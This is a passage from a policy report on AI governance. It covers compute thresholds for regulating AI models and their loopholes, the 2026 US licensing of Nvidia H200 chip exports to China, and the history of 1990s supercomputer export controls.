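Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose counting fine-tuning compute only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They found a small but statistically significant performance improvement of about 2% when fine-tuning reached 14.4%. Their cut-off excludes minor changes but creates a second threshold that developers can stay under. The developer in the example could fine-tune with compute equal to 14% of the original training compute,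 reach a true total of 1.09 × 10^26 and still report 9.6 × 10^25.

It is now harder to argue that this extra work is too small to matter. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 using reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. A compute count that leaves it out could miss a large part of the total.

Even a total that included every operation wouldn't be a good measure of a model's ability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If a developer gets such an improvement with 1% more compute, the official total will barely change.

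### How well compute tracks what a model can do

The case for measuring compute depends on scaling laws, regular relationships between the resources that go into a model and its performance. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as compute grows. They found that ten times more compute reduced the loss by about 11%, if the developer divided the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text.

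Training compute is a good guide to a model's loss, a fair guide to its general ability and a poor guide to the harm it does. Models with lower loss usually have better abilities, but not every ability improves at the same rate. The harm a model does also depends on its safeguards and on who can use it.

Better algorithms gradually weaken the connection between training compute and performance. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, two years of progress would let a developer match an older model trained with 10^25 operations using only 1.25 × 10^24.

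More recent work suggests that gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on a model's scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed or replaced individual innovations in small models and combined the results with those from other papers, which explained a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the rest came from changes that help mainly in large models, especially the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If they are right, small models catch up more slowly than the eight-month figure implies, and a fixed threshold lasts somewhat longer. But the period they studied ends in 2023, before developers began relying heavily on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

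Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a more direct problem. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of which came from its R1 reasoning model. It also trained one of the same base models with large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's examples. That base model had 32 billion parameters and had taken roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the distilled version scored 72.6% and the other version scored 47.0%. The distilled model therefore got much of its ability from computation already done for R1.

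Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for compute savings of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model in this way. They stress that their estimates are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes.

A developer can also use more compute when the model answers a question, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can usually replace a hundredfold increase in training compute, within limits. In mathematics and coding, it can replace more training compute, but each answer also takes more compute. Because every question requires this extra compute, the approach is expensive for a company with millions of users, but less of an obstacle for an attacker who needs a good answer to a single hard problem.

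Because of these changes, a model trained with more compute is no longer reliably more capable. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a less capable model released earlier that year. Training compute still separates the largest models from small ones that cost thousands of times less to train. But when the difference is only about a factor of ten, as it is between 10^25 and 10^26, the developer's other choices can easily matter more.

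### The argument over using compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these limits but still favor compute as a first filter, because regulators can apply it before there is a model to test. Compute is also roughly proportional to the cost of training, so a high threshold spares small companies the expense of regulation. They also argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that cuts its compute will generally end up with a less capable and therefore less risky model.

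The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so governments that fix a number now are likely to miss the risks they care about. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model from the previous year. Llama 3 trained on more text, but its estimated training compute was still only about a fifth of Falcon's (7.2 × 10^23 operations against 3.8 × 10^24). Hooker also objects that counting training operations leaves out techniques that greatly improve a model after training.

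Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. Under both the EU law and the US order, passing the threshold mainly led to reporting, testing and security duties. If a government does require precautions based on compute alone, Heim and Koessler would let developers drop them later if they prove unnecessary. They also see better algorithms as a gradual trend that regulators can follow, not as a way for one company to evade the rules.

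Using a compute threshold as a first filter works well for harmless models above it, since later tests can clear them, but much less well for dangerous models below it, which a regulator relying on the filter will never test. Distillation also weakens the claim that a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer can use it to get more ability from a smaller training run.

One remedy is to let officials add models that the threshold misses. Under the EU law, the Commission can decide that a model has "high-impact capabilities" even if it took less than 10^25 operations to train. But officials first have to find out about a dangerous small model, and its developer had no duty to report it. Hooker's objection is much weaker where officials also look for risky models below the threshold than where the threshold is the only test.

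### Keeping the number current

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a run will reach a threshold set at ten times the current record in about 20 months. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, around 20 models appeared to be above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and no known model was above 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 passed 10^26 in February 2025.

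It is unclear whether a threshold should then be raised or lowered. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a dangerous model can be trained with less compute. But a regulator may want to raise it if the models above it turn out to be fairly harmless, or if cheaper chips bring in so many small developers that the burden becomes unreasonable. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with an attack.

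The simplest way to update a threshold is to revise it on a schedule. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have had a state agency reset the thresholds from January 2027. Developers can plan around a known date, and the agency has to revisit the number. The interval is hard to choose. At fourfold annual growth, the largest runs become 16 times bigger between revisions two years apart, but annual revisions give developers little time to plan and the agency little time to learn.

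A legislature can also delegate the power to change the threshold as technology changes. The EU law lets the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold in response to better algorithms or more efficient hardware, and add other indicators. This is quicker than passing a new law, but it doesn't oblige the Commission to act, and a developer planning a training run two years ahead can't be sure which threshold will apply.

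BIS used such a power to replace its 2022 chip test after a year. An agency may not want to give much warning of a change. When companies asked for more time to adapt, BIS answered in 2023 that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. This is less of a concern with a threshold for training runs, because a developer can't stockpile finished runs as a buyer can stockpile equipment, although it could hurry to start one.

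A third approach is to write a formula that moves the threshold automatically. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^26 operations. One version of the formula ties it to the largest training run so far. If that run's size grows fourfold each year, the threshold rises to 1.6 × 10^27 after two years. The other version holds ability constant by covering any model that performs as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in the starting year. An early draft of the California bill did this, with 2024 as the reference year and standard benchmarks as the test. If the compute needed for the same performance halves every eight months, the threshold falls to 1.25 × 10^25 after two years.

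After two years, one formula therefore gives a threshold 128 times higher than the other, though both are meant to keep the number current. A threshold tied to the largest training run suits a government that worries mostly about abilities nobody has seen before, and it keeps the number of regulated developers small. But it releases older kinds of model from oversight just because someone has built a bigger one. It also requires officials to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. A threshold tied to ability is better suited to a danger that stays the same, such as help with building a weapon. But nobody can run benchmarks on a model before training it, so developers and officials would have to predict the results.

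Governments can also combine compute with other measures. The vetoed bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a later California law reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Limits like these keep small companies exempt as computing gets cheaper, though a small company can still build a dangerous model. Heim and Koessler suggest adding capability tests to identify the most capable models, or user counts to identify the most widely used ones. Neither is available before a training run starts, so they are more useful for deciding what the developer must do before and after release.

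Regulators sometimes have to drop the measure itself, as Bommasani and colleagues anticipate. For hardware, US officials dropped their supercomputer measure, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), in 2006 and chip-to-chip link speed in 2023. Changing the processing-speed threshold would not have fixed the problem in 2023, because the A800 and H800 were already above it.

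## How officials decide a chip license application

The US licensing procedure for AI chips sets the order of steps and the deadlines, but officials have wide discretion over the result. Nvidia's applications to sell its H200 chip in China are the best-documented example, because in November 2026 a congressional committee published records that are normally confidential.

### From filing to recommendation

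An exporter first has to classify its chip by finding the entry on the US list of controlled goods that covers it. For AI chips, this mostly means calculating TPP and performance density and comparing them with the thresholds. An exporter that is unsure can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an official classification. *Part 750*, the regulation on processing applications, gives BIS 14 days to answer.

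If the chip needs a license, the exporter files an online application that describes the goods, their intended use and everyone involved in the sale. After registering the application, BIS has nine days to check the classification, ask for missing information and either decide the case itself or refer it to other departments.

The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application, but they can tell BIS to handle some types alone. Energy is mainly interested in nuclear proliferation. The AI chip rules fall under "regional stability", which concerns Defense and State. Reviewers look at the item and its use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. BIS can also order a pre-license check to try to confirm that the buyer is who it claims to be. If the buyer or its government prevents the check, officials take that into account in their decision.

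Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite a legal basis. If it misses the deadline or leaves these out, BIS treats it as having no objection. A recommendation to approve needs no such justification, so objecting takes more work than agreeing. A presumption of denial partly offsets this, since a department can probably cite it to justify an objection. Under case-by-case review, the department must argue against the particular sale.

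### When the departments disagree

*Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), the executive order behind this procedure, sets out a series of appeals.

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First processing | BIS | 9 days |
| Departmental review | Each department makes a recommendation | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | The chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | 14 days, then 5 to appeal |
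| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
| Export Administration Review Board | Department heads, by majority vote | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
| President | The President | No stated limit |

The stages before an application reaches the President add up to 90 days, the overall limit for settling it or sending it to the President.

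A dissenting department cannot veto a decision, but it can appeal to higher levels. The first appeal must come from a Senate-confirmed official and later ones from the head of the department, so a more senior person has to take responsibility for the objection as it moves up. Commerce has an advantage throughout, because its officials chair the two upper bodies and its Secretary picks the chair of the lowest, the Operating Committee. That chair considers the other departments' views but decides alone. The applicant can present information to the Operating Committee in person. The order creates no right to court review of the decision.

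A review can last longer than the 90-day limit because the clock can stop while the applicant answers questions or negotiates conditions, and during checks abroad or consultations with another government. Nvidia said that the H200 review lasted more than half a year.

If BIS intends to deny a license, it tells the applicant in writing its reasons, as far as national security allows, and any changes that might lead to approval. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal.

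BIS can also return an application without approving or denying it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* (2023) lists five possible reasons: the applicant asked for it back, a license exception applies, the goods are outside Commerce's jurisdiction, documents are missing, or BIS can't reach the applicant for more information. If the exporter files again, the review period starts over.

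An approved license covers only the goods, use and parties named in the application, and officials can add conditions. It is void from the start if the exporter lied to get it, and BIS can revoke any license without notice.

### A threshold that fits two products

Before 2026, an application to sell an H200 to a Chinese company faced a presumption of denial. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let approved customers in China buy the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security implemented this with a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, without a public comment period. Officials now review exports from the United States to users in China and Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

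AMD rates the MI325X at 2,614.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives

TPP = 2,614.9 × 8 = 20,919

That is 81 below the threshold, or 0.4%. Its memory bandwidth is 6,000 gigabytes per second, about 8% below the limit. The H200 is further below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. Nvidia's B200, from the next generation, is far above both, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000.

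Officials seem to have chosen this threshold to fit chips that already existed, whereas Nvidia had designed the A800 and H20 to meet limits already in force. BIS did not explain why it chose 21,000, and any number from 20,920 to 36,000 would have sorted these three products in the same way. The threshold seems to reflect which products the government had decided to allow more than an estimate of how much computing power is dangerous.

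The decision depends on the shipping route as well as the chip. If the same Chinese company wants H200s for a data center in Malaysia, the presumption of denial still applies. It also applies to chips shipped to China from a third country rather than the United States.

### What the exporter has to certify

To get case-by-case review, an exporter must make several certifications and back them with data. If it neither supplies these nor commits to supplying them before export, officials go back to a presumption of denial.

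The exporter has to show that sales to China will not delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips. It must also show that making the chips for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. Officials can check an order book for delays, but capacity is harder to assess because it depends on what the factories would otherwise have made. TSMC makes both the H200 and Nvidia's newer chips, so somebody has to judge whether capacity used for the H200 could have gone to the newer chips.

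The volume limit is more exact. Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, counting from the chip's launch to the date of the application. BIS explains the limit in terms of shipments, while the regulation is written in terms of total TPP, but the result is the same for a single model. If American customers had received one million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China and Macau.

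This limit prevents companies from selling China a chip made only for that market, like the A800. The allowance is half of a chip's American sales, and such a chip has none. But the limit does not cap the total computing power that China can buy, because the allowance grows whenever American customers buy more.

For customer screening, the exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes and that barred parties will not get remote access to them. The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security and procedures for vetting its own customers, and list any intended cloud users from China, Macau and six other countries, including Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's permission to give undisclosed users the weights of models trained on the chips. The rule sets no minimum score for security or vetting, so officials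 decide what is good enough.

Finally, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' specifications before export. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample it picks from each batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, which suspends case-by-case review for the exporter until it finds another. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips have to enter the United States for testing, and the exporter then owes a 25% duty, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The test can establish how fast a chip is, which was already the easiest fact to check, but not who will use it.

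BIS estimated that the 100 extra applications a year would take exporters 28.3 more hours in total, or about 17 minutes each. That might be enough time to fill in the form, but it is hardly enough to gather the evidence on supply, customers and security.

| Part of the system | What the rule fixes | What officials decide |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The speed and density at which a chip needs a license | Very little |
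| Review policy | Case-by-case review below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB per second | Whether to approve a sale, and for how many chips |
| Conditions | The 50% limit and US testing | Whether screening and security are adequate, and any extra terms |
| Checks afterwards | No inspection dates | How to verify the certifications |

Fixed rules determine which chips are eligible and limit the total. Officials decide which companies get chips and how many each receives, and critics have attacked these decisions most.

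### The argument over the change

The government presented the change as good for national security. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, argued that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Presumably, revenue from China would help American chipmakers, and Chinese developers who can buy American chips would keep building on them. The rule also states that its conditions should keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

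At a hearing in July 2026, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that Trump had turned export controls into a bargaining chip in wider negotiations with China. He also complained that Commerce had added no Chinese company to its export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters). Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important.

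The two sides are partly judging the limit against different aims. A limit of half the American volume makes sense for staying ahead of China, since it guarantees a lead in each chip model it covers. But it does little to keep China's military or its AI developers below some level of capability, because half of the American volume is still a large number of chips. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, received approval for 150,000 chips. If they were all H200s in one cluster running at 40% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, they could perform 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for a training run, in about 20 days.

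The President announced the sales before BIS had written the rule, which may have left officials less to decide. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* also describes Kessler pressing staff to speed up approvals. But officials approved far fewer chips than the companies had asked for.

### The released records

The Bureau of Industry and Security normally keeps license applications confidential. Congress can publish them if it finds that secrecy would harm the national interest, and on November 19, 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee did so. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) describes requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000.

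J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news report, cites a BIS summary dated May 11 that says companies asked for 3,444,160 chips and BIS approved 879,868 across 21 applications. An average approved application therefore covered about 42,000 chips. If these were all H200s, their combined TPP would be about 660 million, 55 times the amount that now triggers a license requirement for renting chips to Chinese companies abroad.

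The records cover December 2025 through May 2026, but officials must have approved all the H200 sales in the summary in about the last three months of that period. Almost three months after Trump's announcement, a Commerce official told the House committee that the department had not yet approved any H200 sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China*. More approvals followed, and by July a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms also had clearance.

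Officials approved 26% of the chips requested. That figure is weak evidence of careful review, because applicants choose how many chips to request. In one application, filed in December 2025, Nvidia asked to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, about three times the total eventually approved for Tencent. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, read the figure differently, as a sign that officials weren't approving everything "willy nilly".

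The other 2.56 million chips also weren't necessarily refused. Some of the requests may have been pending, and BIS may have returned others or approved them for smaller quantities. The 50% limit may have forced some of the cuts. To export all 3.44 million chips, the sellers would have needed about 6.9 million American sales of the same models, about a third of all the AI chips that Epoch AI estimates the biggest designers had shipped by late 2025. So the approval rate doesn't show how much of the reduction came from officials' judgment rather than the fixed limit.

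The choice of buyers drew more criticism than the total number of chips approved. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this cast doubt on whether the Commerce Department had done any serious national security review.

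The dates weaken that criticism for some buyers. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, notes that some recipients were added to the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licenses. Being on that list also did not automatically disqualify a buyer under the January rule, which relies on BIS's own lists and definitions of military users. BIS could have barred every company on the Pentagon's list, but it chose to review them case by case. It can still revoke a license if the buyer is added to the list later.

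The evidence on customer screening is more troubling. According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, so the ratings could not help reviewers tell safe buyers from risky ones. Nvidia's applications also named two Chinese firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times had reported that they had empty offices and ties to companies under national security sanctions. Mast discussed BIS approval of sales to them only as a possibility, but Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes both as cleared buyers. If so, officials missed the kind of problem that a pre-license check is meant to find, and a test of the chips' speed would not have revealed it.

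BIS responded that several agencies take part in its decisions and that it had told Congress about denials as well as approvals. Nvidia said its approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

### From approval to delivery

A license permits a sale but doesn't require anyone to complete it. BIS's records from May listed the approved licenses as "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler told the House committee that H200 shipments had begun but were "very few".

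By then the Chinese government was holding back imports. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) attributes this to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. In August Beijing let in the first H200s under its own case-by-case import licenses, as James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported. Each company had to keep most of its US-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. That is awkward under the US rule, which keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers in other countries. (US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so it may be an exception.)

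A sale therefore needed approval from both the American and Chinese governments, which had different aims. Much of the delay came from Beijing, so the small number of deliveries is weak evidence of how strict the American review was.

The delivery figures are also hard to reconcile. Reuters reported in November that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong waiting to enter the mainland. Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25. If each chip sold for $25,000 to $35,000, that would be 69,000 to 96,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the number approved by May. That fits the reported deliveries fairly well, but the chips in Hong Kong would be worth at least $15 billion at the same prices, so most of them can't be part of that quarter's sales.

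On November 17, two days before the committee released the records, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

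## Supercomputer export controls, 1992 to 2006

The US government faced many of the same choices over supercomputer exports in the 1990s. It first required a license for every export above a fixed speed, then moved to thresholds that varied by country and buyer, and later added a notify-and-wait system. Over ten years, it also raised the speed threshold for requiring a license almost a thousandfold.

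Officials measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a rating calculated from its specifications. The Commerce Department adopted the measure in 1991, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

### Licenses for every fast machine

In the early 1980s only American and Japanese companies made supercomputers, and in 1984 their governments agreed to coordinate sales to other countries. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, considers these early controls effective. The machines were few, large and hard to run without the manufacturer's help, so a buyer could hardly acquire one in secret.

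According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), Commerce set the threshold at 195 MTOPS in 1992 and required a license for every export above it. Reviews could be slow. Cray, a leading American manufacturer, applied in 1990 to sell a supercomputer to India, and the deal collapsed in 1993 after India had built its own machine. Industry groups blamed the delay for the lost sale. Supporters of the controls told Johnston that the delay had slowed India's nuclear weapons work, and that India would not have had to build a machine if one of Cray's foreign competitors had been willing to sell it one.

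By 1993 the 195 MTOPS threshold was holding up sales of workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used. That autumn the Clinton administration announced that it would raise the threshold to 2,000, but the Commerce Department's figure for 1994 was 1,500. Accounts differ on why. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that Japan objected to the United States acting alone and would go no higher than 1,500. Johnston credits lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which worked against the spread of weapons. Both may have contributed.

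Wider international coordination was also weakening. Any member of CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War export control group, could block another member's sale, but the group disbanded in 1994. Members of its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, each decide for themselves what to license.

The Commerce and Defense Departments then commissioned a study from Stanford University, by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. *Building on the Basics* (1995) concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that computers of up to 7,000 would be by 1997. It counted computers as uncontrollable, roughly, if tracking them would cost more than government and industry were willing to pay. It also found that many American national security programs used computers of about 7,000 MTOPS, or of 10,000 and above. A threshold of around 7,000 might therefore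 be both enforceable and useful.

### Four tiers of countries

President Clinton announced a new system in October 1995, and it took effect in January 1996. It divided countries into four tiers based on factors such as their weapons programs, their own export controls and their relations with the United States.

| Tier | Examples | When an export needed a license in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | Never |
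| 2 | Latin America, South Korea, Southeast Asia | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related users, above 7,000 for all others |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | Almost always, and officials approved virtually nothing |

For tiers 1 and 2, this was close to a pure bright-line rule. In tier 3, exporters selling computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS had to decide whether the buyer was military. They could ship at once if they judged the buyer to be civilian, but otherwise they had to apply for a license and might lose the sale.

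The number of license applications fell from 459 in fiscal 1995 to 125 in fiscal 1997, and approvals fell from 395 to 42, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). Exports grew quickly over the same period. Commerce licensed 301 machines above 1,500 MTOPS in 1995, and companies reported exporting 3,330 above 2,000 MTOPS in 1997. GAO cautioned that the policy change might not fully explain these trends.

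The tiers removed a lot of low-risk licensing work. Of the 301 machines in 1995, 231 were for countries that would soon be in tier 1, and officials denied only one application that year. In 1997 they denied six out of a much smaller number, as one would expect if the easy cases no longer needed a license. From January 1996 to September 1997, about 72% of exported machines went to tier 1 and only 5.5% to tier 3. But those exports included 77 machines that went to China without individual licenses.

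### American machines in weapons laboratories

US officials refused applications from Hewlett-Packard and IBM to supply supercomputers to Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy. In February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that the ministry had obtained several machines from another American company, Silicon Graphics, without a license. They were for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. According to media reports, their speed was about 4,500 MTOPS, between the two tier 3 thresholds, so whether the sale needed a license depended on who the buyer was.

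The head of Silicon Graphics said that Russian officials had described the purpose as environmental science, and that the company had been naive. Johnston notes that a 1995 Commerce Department handbook listed the laboratory as a nuclear weapons design facility, and that the laboratory's own website also made this clear. A careful exporter could have identified this buyer without secret intelligence.

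IBM machines also reached Arzamas-16, another Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16 of them, while GAO refers to 17 computers at an unnamed weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Russia refused to return the machines but eventually moved them to a commercial computing center in the same city.

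Officials found a Sun Microsystems computer in China at the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a weapons research institute run by the Chinese military. One of Sun's distributors in Hong Kong had allegedly sold it in 1997 without a license, and it went back to the United States that November. GAO found that exporters had particular trouble telling civilian from military buyers in China, partly because only the US government had some of the information they needed.

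Buyers could also avoid the threshold by upgrading computers after purchase. Johnston cites reports from June 1997 that China had bought computers rated at about 1,900 MTOPS and added circuit boards that took them well above 2,000. GAO asked government agencies for evidence of illegal upgrades, but they had none. Such upgrades were technically possible, but it is unclear how common they were.

Some cases probably remain unknown. Gary Milhollin, a critic of the looser controls, told Congress that the government might never have learned of the Silicon Graphics sale if Mikhailov hadn't boasted about it.

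### Ten days to object

Congress responded with a provision in the defense authorization act, which Clinton signed on November 18, 1997, after the White House dropped a veto threat. Exporters could no longer decide on their own whether to sell a tier 3 buyer a computer above 2,000 MTOPS without a license. They had to notify Commerce first, and Commerce passed the notice to Defense, State, Energy and ACDA. If any of the five agencies objected in writing within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a license. Otherwise, it could ship.

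The act also required inspections after delivery. Before raising the notification threshold, the President had to justify the increase to Congress and then wait six months. According to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened*, reports of American machines in Russian and Chinese military research facilities had prompted these changes. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, called the new requirements unrealistic and said they would help foreign competitors.

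In their summary for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the act as partly a response to the Cox Committee, a House committee that investigated transfers of technology to China. This cannot be right, because the House did not create the committee until 1998, and the committee's public report came out in May 1999, eighteen months after Clinton signed the act.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) tracked 938 proposed exports between February 1998 and March 1999. Officials allowed 828 (88%) without a license, returned nine because the paperwork was incomplete, and required license applications for the other 101.

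| Buyer's country | Applications | Approved | Denied | Returned without action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 59 | 9 | 3 | 47 |
| India | 21 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| Israel | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Russia | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Others | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 101 | 16 | 6 | 79 |

The formal denial rate was only 6%, but a returned application also blocked the export, because it left the exporter without a license. On that basis, an objection stopped the sale in 85 of the 101 cases. Some of these sales might have failed anyway. Commerce returned some applications because the exporter had not supplied further information within 30 days, and others because the customer had canceled or changed the order. In some cases the exporter switched to a computer below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no license. Commerce did not track resubmitted applications, although one of its licensing officers recalled very few.

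All 16 approved licenses carried the same three conditions. The buyer could not pass the computer on without permission and had to follow a security plan, and the exporter had to confirm delivery and installation. Officials used judgment to decide who could buy, but the terms were effectively fixed.

ACDA objected to 59 of the exports and Defense to 55, with some overlap. State objected to 14, Commerce to three and Energy to none. These figures may exaggerate the differences, since an agency often stayed silent once another had objected. Still, the outcome seems to have depended a good deal on which agencies took part. ACDA objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications buyers because it believed the buyers had close ties to the military. Twelve days after the period GAO studied, ACDA became part of the State Department.

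Officials also disagreed about which objections were valid. State opposed two sales to Chinese public security bodies on human rights grounds, but Commerce thought only the risk of military or weapons-related use should count.

GAO considered the process a success because it identified nine suspect buyers who had previously received American machines without a license. Commerce replied that these nine amounted to only 2.61% of the earlier unlicensed exports. The figure is also a poor measure of how often exporters had misjudged their customers. Four of the nine buyers were in India, and officials objected to them because of sanctions the United States imposed after India's nuclear tests in May 1998. Exporters could not have known about those sanctions when they made the earlier sales.

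### Why the threshold kept rising

The tier 3 thresholds stayed the same from January 1996 until July 1999. The government then raised the civilian threshold from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS immediately and the military threshold from 2,000 to 6,500 six months later. It raised the civilian threshold to 20,000 in February 2000. That August, it set a single threshold of 28,000 for civilian and military buyers, which it raised to 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later.

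The thresholds rose mainly because ordinary business servers were reaching them. Manufacturers could build a server with four or eight of Intel's mass-market processors, and each new generation of processor was faster. Several new thresholds were just above the rating of a machine that companies were about to sell.

| Announced | New civilian threshold (MTOPS) | Server expected on the market | Its rating (MTOPS) |
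|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Eight Intel Pentium III Xeon processors | 12,251 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Eight next-generation processors | 26,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 32 Intel Itanium processors | About 190,000 |

The first row comes from manufacturers' estimates in GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a second report from that year. The server was 0.4% below the new threshold, the same margin as AMD's MI325X chip under the January 2026 rule. Here too, officials appear to have set the threshold to let a particular product through.

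Some increase in the thresholds was unavoidable. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that most new desktop computers in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. If the 1996 thresholds had still applied, an exporter would have needed a license to sell an office PC to a military buyer in China, and many PCs would have needed one for any Chinese buyer.

Congress had made the notification procedure much harder to change than the threshold. In January 2001 Clinton said he supported ending controls on these computers, because no meaningful standard was left, but the 1997 act required him to keep them. He recommended that the next administration ask Congress to repeal the relevant provisions. The House rejected repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207. By then the tier 3 threshold was 27 times its 1996 level for civilian buyers and 95 times for military ones, so the procedure covered far fewer machines.

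### Clustering and a new measure

A buyer could get around even a well-chosen threshold for single machines by connecting many ordinary computers into a cluster, where each works on part of the same problem. In May 1999 a technical committee that advised Commerce reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. This was two and a half times the threshold of 28,000 that the government set more than a year later. Connecting the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost, according to an analysis by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

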